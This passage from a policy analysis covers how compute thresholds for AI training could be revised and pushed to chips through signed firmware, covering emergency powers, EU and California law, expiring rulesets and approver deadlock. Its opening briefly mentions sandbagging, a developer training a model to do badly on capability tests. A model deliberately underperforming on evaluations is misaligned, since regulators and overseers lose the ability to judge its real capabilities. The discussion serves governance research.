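Developers supply both the model and the record of its computation, so they can distort either. A developer that feared a lower cap could train its model to do badly on the tests, a practice called sandbagging. One that wanted to restrict its rivals could tune a model to the test questions to raise its score. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported computation. The developer may have under-reported, which calls for an inspection, or found a better method, which calls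 for a lower cap. Evaluators would have to find out which before they changed the cap for everyone.

Testing also comes late, since developers must train a dangerous model before anyone can discover that it is dangerous. Some capabilities take even longer to appear. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market. If the developer has published the weights by then, lowering the cap comes too late. Evaluators could lower the cap when they find weaker capabilities that tend to appear earlier, but they would sometimes do so unnecessarily.

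### Discretion in an emergency

No regular procedure can deal with a sudden breakthrough, so Erben and colleagues suggest also allowing emergency changes. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, for example, lets its Director-General change a threshold for 30 days. The evidence for an emergency change might come from an intelligence agency, a whistleblower, or a developer alarmed by its own results. Much of it would be secret, and the official who decides would have little time to check it.

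That makes this rule the easiest to abuse. A government could pass on a false report to stop a rival's training run, and the official could declare an emergency for political reasons. The official is also likely to wait too long, for fear of being blamed for halting legitimate work around the world. An agreement could reduce both dangers by allowing the official only to lower thresholds, making each reduction expire automatically, and requiring an independent panel to examine the evidence afterwards.

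Routine progress doesn't justify using the power. Even at g = 16, the computation needed for a given capability falls by only about 20% in 30 days. Using the power makes sense when a single discovery cuts that computation severalfold, or when somebody finds that a model below the cap is dangerous.

### When a falling cap reaches ordinary computing

A cap that keeps falling eventually affects people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. At g = 6, a cap of 10^26 FLOP drops to 10^22 in just over five years. A server with eight H100 chips running at full speed can perform 10^22 operations in about two weeks, so by then the cap would restrict the equipment of a small company or a university department.

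If chips counted every operation, not just those used for AI training, scientific computing would reach a lower cap sooner. An exascale supercomputer, which performs 10^18 operations per second, would take about three years to reach 10^26, but less than 12 days to reach 10^24 and less than three hours to reach 10^22. Many climate and physics simulations would exceed the lower caps. Regulators could exempt simulations, but then either the chip or an official would have to recognise them, and a developer could try to disguise training as a simulation.

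As the cap falls, hidden facilities without the enforcement mechanism also become harder to find. A secret project would need around 10,000 H100s running at full speed to perform 10^26 operations in about four months, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that is roughly the smallest site satellites can reliably detect. Once the cap has fallen to 10^25, after 15 months at g = 6, a violator needs only 1,000 chips, and the cooling equipment for a site that size looks like that on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. In one test they cite, software that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, about the power that 10,000 H100s need, but missed all four smaller ones.

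Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the cap level at which a measure stops working. They argue that monitoring known chips and tracking new ones would still work at low caps, although the cost would rise with the number of people able to break the rules. A revision formula that ignored the breaking point for detection would keep lowering the cap after inspectors could no longer enforce it.

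Aarne and Petrie recommend exempting consumer graphics cards. They argue that if small amounts of computation became dangerous, restricting new cards would achieve little because nobody could recall the old ones. They suggest giving manufacturers an incentive to limit what most consumer chips can do, just as game consoles already make it hard to run other software.

The parties could also agree on a floor below which the cap would not fall without new negotiations. They would then accept that the cap could no longer contain the original capability, and would have to rely on other measures, such as protecting model weights and restricting research. A floor is easier to defend if the parties choose it before the cap reaches it, because many more owners would be lobbying for an exemption once the cap was that low.

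### How the European Union and California assign revision

The EU and California both have laws that provide for revising their thresholds, though neither enforces its threshold through chips. In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings duties such as testing and reporting serious incidents. Article 51(3) requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when this is necessary for the threshold to "reflect the state of the art". The Commission does so through delegated acts, which need no new law.

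The article gives algorithmic improvements and better hardware as examples of reasons to change the threshold, although algorithmic improvements can justify lowering it and better hardware can justify raising it. The preamble is clearer about the purpose, defining the capabilities in question as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission has also said it may update the threshold so that it continues to single out those models. Both statements favour raising the threshold as the largest projects grow.

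France wanted the EU threshold revised before the rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). By July, France and Germany were both pushing for a higher number to ease the burden on local companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26 for a different reason: the old figure would catch more models than regulators could examine.

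The Commission's priorities for 2026 apparently included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that in April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but not the duties on general-purpose models. The 27 July text of *Article 51* on the AI Act Service Desk still sets the threshold at 10^25, and no delegated act changing it is publicly known as of late 2026.

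EU lawmakers settled the Act's content in December 2023. If the threshold had since grown with the largest training runs, at the four- to fivefold yearly rate that Erben and colleagues report, it would have reached between 6×10^26 and 1.3×10^27 by December 2026. If it had instead tracked a fixed capability, it would have fallen to about 5×10^22 at g = 6. The unchanged threshold is therefore too low to track the largest runs and too high to track a fixed capability.

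An outdated threshold does less harm in the EU than it would in a chip that checks only a number, because the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to assess these definitions every year and recommend whether to update them. The stated purpose is to keep the definition of a frontier model covering models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence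 development".

The department must consider federal and international standards and the views of academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies. It should also prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether the law will apply to them. The last preference is a reason to use computation rather than capability tests, since developers can't test a model before they train it.

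Under the final version of SB 53, the department can only send recommendations to the Legislature, which kept the power to update the definition. An earlier version would have let the Attorney General update a key definition by regulation, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update the definition of covered models every year.

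The first recommendations from California's annual review are due by 1 January 2027. The state's list of required reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows none filed so far, so the review has not led to any change in the 10^26 figure. A rule for AI chips would need both a fixed deadline for review and reviewers with the power to change the threshold. California sets a deadline but doesn't give its reviewers that power, while the Commission can change its threshold but has no fixed deadline.

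### Criteria other than computation

Some critics object to relying on a single number. CERRE (2025), a research centre in Brussels, argues that the EU's one-dimensional thresholds depart from the AI Act's original technology-neutral approach. Lawmakers had meant to regulate AI systems by their use, and added the compute thresholds after large general-purpose models such as ChatGPT appeared.

Erben and colleagues, who support compute thresholds, warn that every definition of training computation encourages developers to design models that technically comply with the rule but defeat its purpose. They would therefore count all computation that directly contributes to a model's weights unless the rules list an exception. They also warn that thresholds would become useless for prevention if developers kept reusing old base models and improving them with additional training that uses little computation.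 They saw no sign of this in 2025. However, OpenAI's GPT-5 outscored GPT-4.5 with less training computation, which suggests that developers can at least move in that direction.

An earlier paper with the same title, Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), proposes using computation only as a first filter. A developer that crossed the threshold would have to notify the regulator and have the model evaluated, and the results would help determine which precautions to require. Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update the threshold and add other measures over time.

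The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* includes one such measure, which combines a model's scores on several tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. A statistical technique called principal components analysis weights each test according to how models' scores vary together. The regulator then compares the model's combined score with that of a reference model. The choice of reference model again depends on the threshold's purpose. A permanent reference model defines a fixed capability, while one that the regulator regularly replaces with the latest leading model follows the frontier.

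Another study in the collection, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, proposes considering how widely people use a model, since a biased model, for example, does more harm if millions rely on it. The EU's preamble adds the quality and size of the training data, the model's autonomy, and the tools it can use. Some experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also support letting developers rebut the presumption of risk, according to Bertuzzi.

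A chip can count operations, but it cannot measure a company's revenue, how many people use a model, or how the model performs on a biosecurity test. Whoever signs the chip's usage licences would have to apply these criteria. The chips could pause a training run at the threshold while evaluators examined the partly trained model, and the regulator could then sign or refuse a licence for the rest of the run. A developer that rebutted the presumption could likewise get a licence to continue, and the cap would stay the same for everyone else. But each pause would leave expensive chips idle unless the developer had other permitted work for them, and a partly trained model may not yet show the capability evaluators are looking for.

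## How would a revised threshold reach chips already in use?

If the parties to an agreement halve a training cap from 10^26 to 5×10^25 FLOP, the chips in their data centres will keep enforcing the old cap until somebody puts the new one in a signed file and each chip loads it. A cut of this size would be needed every three months to offset a sixteenfold yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency. Design papers describe most of the steps for updating the chips, and Tor and Cloudflare, two networks that already send frequent updates to many machines, give some idea of what can go wrong.

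### From the agreed text to the chip

Programmers first have to turn the text of the revised threshold into a rule that a chip can check. If the cap is stored in a parameter file, they only have to change one value. Other rules require more interpretation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a firmware update that forbids training across more than 16 chips. Somebody would have to decide how a chip would distinguish training from other work, and whether 17 chips that exchange data once a day count as one run.

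A treaty body's technical staff would be the natural choice to decide how the treaty's text should be turned into code. If nobody is given this job, the vendor's engineers will make those decisions as they write the code. Negotiators could limit the engineers' discretion by agreeing on test cases along with the text. For instance, a run of 4.9×10^25 FLOP must finish, one of 5.1×10^25 must stop, and a model saved at 4×10^25 must keep its count when the owner loads it again.

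Reviewers then have to check whether the new version does what the text requires. For the offline licensing design, Petrie advises testing every release thoroughly for vulnerabilities. The new version must also let lawful workloads keep running, and Petrie and Aarne list rare false alarms as a design goal for flexHEG. A vendor can test whether firmware runs on its own chips, but the approvers need their own laboratories to test whether it enforces the agreed cap. Otherwise each approver may assume that another has checked, and all of them could sign a faulty release.

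Each approver should sign the exact file that its own staff examined, because signing whatever the treaty body's secretariat sends would in effect give the secretariat that approver's vote.

Distributing a ruleset is easy, because every owner can receive the same file by any route. For air-gapped chips, which have no connection to outside networks, staff can carry the file in on a storage device or install a data diode, a link that physically allows data to enter a secure facility but not to leave through it.

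Usage licences can be harder to deliver. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a chip with thousands of small security circuits. Each circuit produces a random number and accepts only a licence signed for that number. This prevents an owner from using a licence twice, but the random numbers have to leave the facility, so a one-way link into it is not enough. Licences tied to a chip's permanent identity number can be delivered over a one-way link, but owners can stockpile them.

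Either the vendor or the regulator could publish the update. If neither is required to, an owner can claim never to have received it. Counting the deadline from the publication date would remove that excuse.

The owner's staff then install the update, which interrupts running work because new firmware loads when a chip starts. In the offline licensing design, a chip that powers down also loses the unused part of its licence, which could be almost six days of work with Petrie's sample licence. The regulator could send a replacement licence with each update. For chips sold before the mechanism existed, Petrie suggests that a law could compel the first installation. Otherwise, governments could make installation a condition of favourable treatment in later export licence applications, and vendors could make it a condition of the warranty.

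Finally, the owner has to prove which version is running, using a report signed by the chip. Petrie wants the report to include the rollback protection counter as well as the firmware version. A chip with new firmware but an old counter could still return to the old rules. Inspectors also need a register of all chips to compare with the reports. Without one, they can check only the chips whose owners chose to report. None of these steps stops somebody who can defeat the hardware.

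### Voluntary updates and stricter thresholds

If a chip only reports on its work, its owner can decide when to update. The chip's signed statement names the rules it checked, as Petrie and Aarne point out, so an inspector who wants proof of compliance with the new cap can reject a statement about the old one. An owner who never updates can't produce the required proof.

Voluntary updates don't work for a chip that blocks computations, because an owner planning a run of 8×10^25 FLOP that the new ruleset would block gains by keeping the old one. States could require owners to prove which version they run and punish those who fall behind. Aarne and Petrie think this might work in some cases, but they note that an owner could install the update, prove that it is running, and then return to the old firmware if the chips allow it. Rollback protection would prevent that, but the owner could still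 delay installing the update.

### Expiring rulesets and minimum versions

Aarne and Petrie would therefore give each ruleset an expiry date. A clock in the device tracks the time, and if the owner has not installed a newer ruleset by that date, the device locks or falls back on its baseline ruleset. They suggest a lifetime of about a month for the earliest firmware, so that owners get bug fixes quickly, and perhaps three months once the firmware is stable. Each update sets its own lifetime, so the approvers could return to shorter ones if AI development sped up, but they could not shorten the lifetime of a ruleset already in use.

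Petrie and Aarne describe an alternative based on usage licences. Each licence states the lowest firmware version it will work with. To enforce the new cap, a regulator would issue only licences that require firmware that includes it, and chips with older firmware would stop when their current licences ran out.

The chip needs a reliable way to detect when its allowance has run out. It can use a secure clock or count its own cycles, but if it counts cycles, an owner could leave chips idle and use the saved allowance under the old cap after everyone else had updated. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring usage reports to prevent this. In the offline licensing design, the regulator could similarly demand proof that chips had used their old licences before issuing more.

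Licences also shift some power from the approvers to whoever issues the licences. The issuer could not write new rules, but it could force owners to install any release the approvers had signed, including one they meant to be optional. It could also stop chips from working by withholding licences.

With either method, an owner can ignore a new cap for at most the interval between renewals. The table shows how much the computation needed for a fixed capability falls in that time.

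| Interval between renewals | Renewals per year | Fall at a sixfold yearly improvement | Fall at a sixteenfold yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 | 36% | 50% |
| 1 month | 12 | 14% | 21% |
| 1 week | 52 | 3% | 5% |
| 1 day | 365 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 10 minutes | About 52,600 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Making routine revisions more than once a month brings little benefit. Even over a full month, efficiency gains would lower the required computation by 21%, which is less than the usual uncertainty in measuring a run's computation.

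### Three months or ten minutes

Dalrymple wants updates every ten minutes for emergencies, which is roughly 13,000 times as often as with a three-month lifetime. Chips would receive the signed rules by broadcast, through a data diode where necessary. Dalrymple does not specify what a chip should do if it misses a broadcast, although that would largely determine how disruptive the system was.

Chips could receive a signed message every ten minutes without anybody writing new rules that often, because nearly all the messages would confirm the existing ruleset. A chip that stopped receiving them would halt. Licences that lasted a few days would stop most training runs in time, since a cluster of 10,000 H100 chips at full speed performs about 2.6×10^24 operations in three days, a twentieth of the new cap. The ten-minute interval would matter more for a finished model that was already doing damage,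 for example by attacking computer networks.

If the intervals are short, a brief communication failure can also stop legal work. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore contact or to deliver new licences by satellite or by hand. The number of licences can also become very large. One of Petrie's estimates assumes a million chips with 1,000 security circuits each and two licences per circuit per day, which requires 2 billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. Ten-minute licences would require 72 times as many. Computers could produce them automatically, but officials could not examine each one.

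Fast distribution can also spread mistakes quickly. Cloudflare, whose network delivers traffic for many websites, had a major failure on 18 November 2025 because of a file that a database query generated every five minutes (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers were gradually updating the database, and the query produced a faulty file whenever it ran on an updated part. Each new file could be good or bad, so the network repeatedly recovered and failed again, which made the problem harder to understand. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that the failure lasted about two hours and ten minutes, and the company named its plan to prevent similar outages "Fail Small".

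A faulty ruleset could be harder to correct because rollback protection would stop chips from reinstalling the previous version. The approvers could keep a signed copy of the old rules in reserve under a higher version number, but anyone who obtained it could avoid the new cap. Trying each release on a small share of chips first would limit the damage, but owners outside the trial would keep the looser cap for longer.

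Trials and outside review fit within a three-month cycle but not a ten-minute one. Renewals could still be daily and automatic if the approvers changed the rules only after weeks of review.

### If the approvers cannot agree in time

Approvers may miss a deadline without any serious disagreement. Tor, a network that hides its users' locations by passing their traffic through a series of relays, can tolerate this. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) explain in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* that users' software accepted a list of relays only if a majority of nine servers had signed it. Each list has set times at which it becomes valid, stops being fresh and, later, expires. The Tor Project requires at least three lists to be valid at any moment, so a failed vote does not immediately stop the network. The servers use the median of their proposed times,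 so one extreme proposal cannot move the expiry date very far.

A treaty could copy this by issuing a ruleset every month that stayed valid for three months. The approvers could then miss two months before any chip stopped. But a chip owner may prefer the old cap, unlike Tor's users, who have little reason to prefer an old list. A longer validity period would protect against missed votes but give owners more time to ignore the new cap.

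If the disagreement lasts, all flexHEG devices eventually lock down. Aarne and Petrie warn that an approver could use the approaching deadline to extract concessions on other matters. The danger would be greatest if that approver had found a way around the restrictions on its own chips, since it could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign. Falling back on the baseline ruleset would make a deadlock less disruptive but would still stop frontier development.

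They therefore suggest letting some of the approvers extend the current ruleset without the consent of the rest. In the simplest version, one signature is enough. But suppose three powers sign the new cap of 5×10^25 FLOP, and one of them secretly also signs a three-month extension of the old ruleset. It installs the extension in a few of its data centres. The chips there cannot detect that a newer ruleset exists, so they continue to accept runs of up to 10^26 FLOP.

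Requiring more signatures makes it harder to extend the old rules secretly but lets a smaller group block an extension, so no quorum protects fully against both. With three approvers and a two-signature rule, any two could secretly extend the old rules, and any two could refuse an extension until the third gave in. With five approvers and a two-signature rule, a secret extension takes two approvers and blocking one takes four. Requiring four signatures reverses those numbers.

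Aarne and Petrie also consider having chips prove which firmware version they run. This would reveal an old ruleset on any chip that inspectors could check. But a state could move some of its chips to a secret data centre and claim they had gone missing in transit. Signing devices that refuse to sign conflicting updates would help only if no copy of the key existed outside them. The devices would also need a rule for cases where an approver honestly signed an extension in February, when talks seemed to have failed, and everyone then agreed on a new cap in March. Keeping extensions short, perhaps two weeks, would limit the harm in such cases.

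Witness cosigning, which Syta and colleagues propose, could make secret extensions much riskier. Before software accepts a signed statement, it checks that a large group of independent witnesses has signed it too. The witnesses record the statements they see, so a conflicting one soon becomes public, but they do not have to judge whether a statement is wise. In tests, more than 8,000 witnesses could sign together in about two seconds, and the combined signature was around 100 bytes. A device can check this signature offline, so the method would also work for an air-gapped AI chip.

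If chips accepted an extension only with enough witnesses' signatures, the state in the example would have to show them the extension. Syta and colleagues write that with more than 3,000 witnesses who each check every entry in a shared log, up to 1,000 colluding witnesses could not get conflicting versions accepted. This would not prevent an open violation, and the approvers would have to find many witnesses that no state could control. They would also need a rule for absent witnesses, who could otherwise cause a new deadlock. Syta and colleagues designed the system for internet services, and applying it to AI chips would take further work.

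Aarne and Petrie also consider deliberately allowing deadlock, so that AI development continues only with the consent of all the main parties. Chandra and colleagues use a similar principle for AI agents, where each licence covers one voting period and people have to renew their support. Locking every device over a disagreement about research would be excessive, so Aarne and Petrie suggest applying the veto only to chips used for AI development. Chips that run finished models could use a baseline ruleset that permits their normal work. The approvers would have to decide in advance which work belongs on which chips.

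### The state that updates last

States that sign the same ruleset may not all install it on the same day. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state could secretly wait until the others had updated. Rollback protection would stop the others from returning to the old rules, so only the state that waited could exceed the new cap. With 10,000 H100 chips running at full speed, it could perform about 7.8×10^25 operations in three months and finish a run that the other states' chips would block.

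A common starting date would remove this advantage. Tor's lists state when they become valid, and a ruleset could do the same. Owners would install the new version and exchange proof during the three months, but the new cap would take effect only on the day the old ruleset expired everywhere. Every new cap would therefore take the full three months to come into force, even if most owners were ready after a week.

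Petrie and colleagues suggest that parties could take turns making binding commitments on part of their devices, dividing one risky step into several smaller ones. Each state might update a tenth of its chips, prove that it had done so, and wait for the others to do the same before updating the next tenth. If one state stopped cooperating, the others would have restricted only slightly more of their chips than it had.

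Updating chips in rounds works less well for a cap on single training runs than for a limit on total capacity. Before the final round, a state with 100,000 H100 chips would still have 10,000 chips under the old cap, enough for the run of 7.8×10^25 operations in the example. The last rounds would therefore have to be smaller, or all the states would have to complete them together.

### Security fixes

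A firmware release often has to contain repairs as well as new rules. If both come in the same file, a state can't reject a lower cap without also rejecting the repair. Supporters of the cap could also wait for an urgent repair and attach their proposal to it. After publishing a repair, the approvers need to raise the minimum version, or owners who benefit from the flaw could keep using the faulty release until it expired.

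Separating security repairs from cap changes could reduce such bargaining. *Empowering IoT Firmware Secure Update with Customization Rights* (2025) describes a method for small internet-connected devices that verifies functional and security updates in separate branches. An AI chip could similarly require fewer signatures for a security repair than for a new cap, and reject any repair that altered the parameter file.

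A firmware bug fix can change the effective cap without changing the number. If the old firmware missed half of a chip's operations, a correct counter would halve the amount of real work that fits under 5×10^25 FLOP. Reviewers would have to run the same test cases on both firmware versions and ask for the larger set of signatures if the results changed materially.

Urgent repairs also leave less time for testing. On 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after its earlier failure, Cloudflare stopped serving traffic for 28% of the applications on its network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare attributes this second outage to configuration changes meant to protect against a newly discovered, industry-wide vulnerability. Approvers may sometimes have to accept a similar risk, since a known flaw in the cap could be worse than a short interruption. In most cases, a small trial before general release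 would still be worth a delay of an hour or two.

### Checking that an update changes only what was agreed

People write firmware as readable source code, which a compiler turns into the binary file that a chip runs. Publishing the source code helps outsiders only if they can confirm that the binary came from it. A reproducible build makes this possible, because anyone who compiles the same source in the same way gets an identical file. A university or a foreign government could compile the published code, hash the result, and compare that hash with the one the approvers signed.

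A public log of signed releases would also help prevent a vendor or a group of approvers from giving one country's chips a different file under the same version number. Syta and colleagues mention that governments might force vendors to send altered updates to particular users, and they propose having witnesses check that only one file exists for each version number. Chips that required the witnesses' signatures would reject a file the witnesses had never seen.

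The checking can happen before or after release. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) proposes a public log whose monitors rebuild software packages independently, and a slow rebuild does not delay the release. The paper contrasts this with CHAINIAC, an earlier system in which a verifier can stop a release it cannot reproduce. For a routine change to an AI threshold, checking before release is better, because rollback protection makes a bad release hard to undo. In an emergency, the approvers might publish first and let monitors check afterwards.

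A matching hash shows that the binary came from the published code, but that code could still contain a hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They recommend that designers from rival states justify each choice to one another in detail. A parameter file is much easier to check, since anyone can read that the cap has fallen from 10^26 to 5×10^25, and this is a strong reason to keep routine revisions out of the code.

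Full publication is not always possible. A detailed description of a repair can show attackers the flaw before owners have installed the repair, and Dalrymple accepts that some rules may contain confidential data for use in evaluations. The approvers' own experts could examine these parts in private and publish them later, but until then everyone else would have to trust those experts. Much of the design of existing AI chips is also proprietary, and Petrie and Aarne think auditors would find it harder to verify firmware on such a chip than on a dedicated guarantee processor with an open design.

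### Chips from several vendors

The parties can agree on one cap, but programmers may have to implement it separately for each vendor's chips, which can differ in how they count operations, load firmware and report their version. Ansari notes that the attestation function in NVIDIA's H100 is on the AI chip, while AMD's mainly concerns the central processor. An inspector would need a way to compare reports from both. The same test cases should produce the same decisions on every make of chip, or developers would buy from whichever vendor's chips counted the fewest operations.

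Vendors would also finish their updates at different times. If the new cap took effect on each vendor's chips as soon as their firmware was ready, customers of the slowest vendor would keep the old cap longest. A common starting date would avoid this but let the slowest vendor delay everyone. The treaty body could set a deadline after which chips without a working update would run only under the baseline ruleset, so that a delay would hurt the vendor responsible for it.

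Petrie and Aarne want flexHEG to work with different types of AI chip for this reason. One option they favour is to put the guarantee processor in the component that connects a chip to the network, which third parties could modify. Several makes of chip could then share much of their rule-checking code, so reviewers would have less to examine.

Rival blocs might refuse to share a processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could design its own. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs did not match. Neither bloc could then loosen a cap through a hidden flaw in its own processor. In their illustration, the second processor raises overhead from 5% to 10%. Updates would become more delicate, however, because owners would have to switch both processors to the new ruleset at the same time. If two programmers read the treaty slightly differently,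 a device could lock even though both had acted honestly.

Some chips could never receive a revised threshold because they lack the necessary hardware. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) tells organisations to write security features into their purchase contracts, including attestation and a root of trust (the component where a chip's security checks begin). Buyers have to request these features before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. States would therefore need to agree on the features years before they agreed on many of the thresholds that the chips would enforce.

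If a verifier approved each workload, most threshold changes would not require updating the chips. Chips would run only workloads with a valid signature, an arrangement that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates could be ready in two to five years. Lowering the cap from 10^26 to 5×10^25 FLOP would change the verifier's instructions but not the firmware, and the new cap would apply to every vendor's chips from the next approval onwards. But the verifier might need substantial access to developers' algorithms, and would have to judge every run separately instead of leaving the chip to apply a rule that all the approvers had signed.
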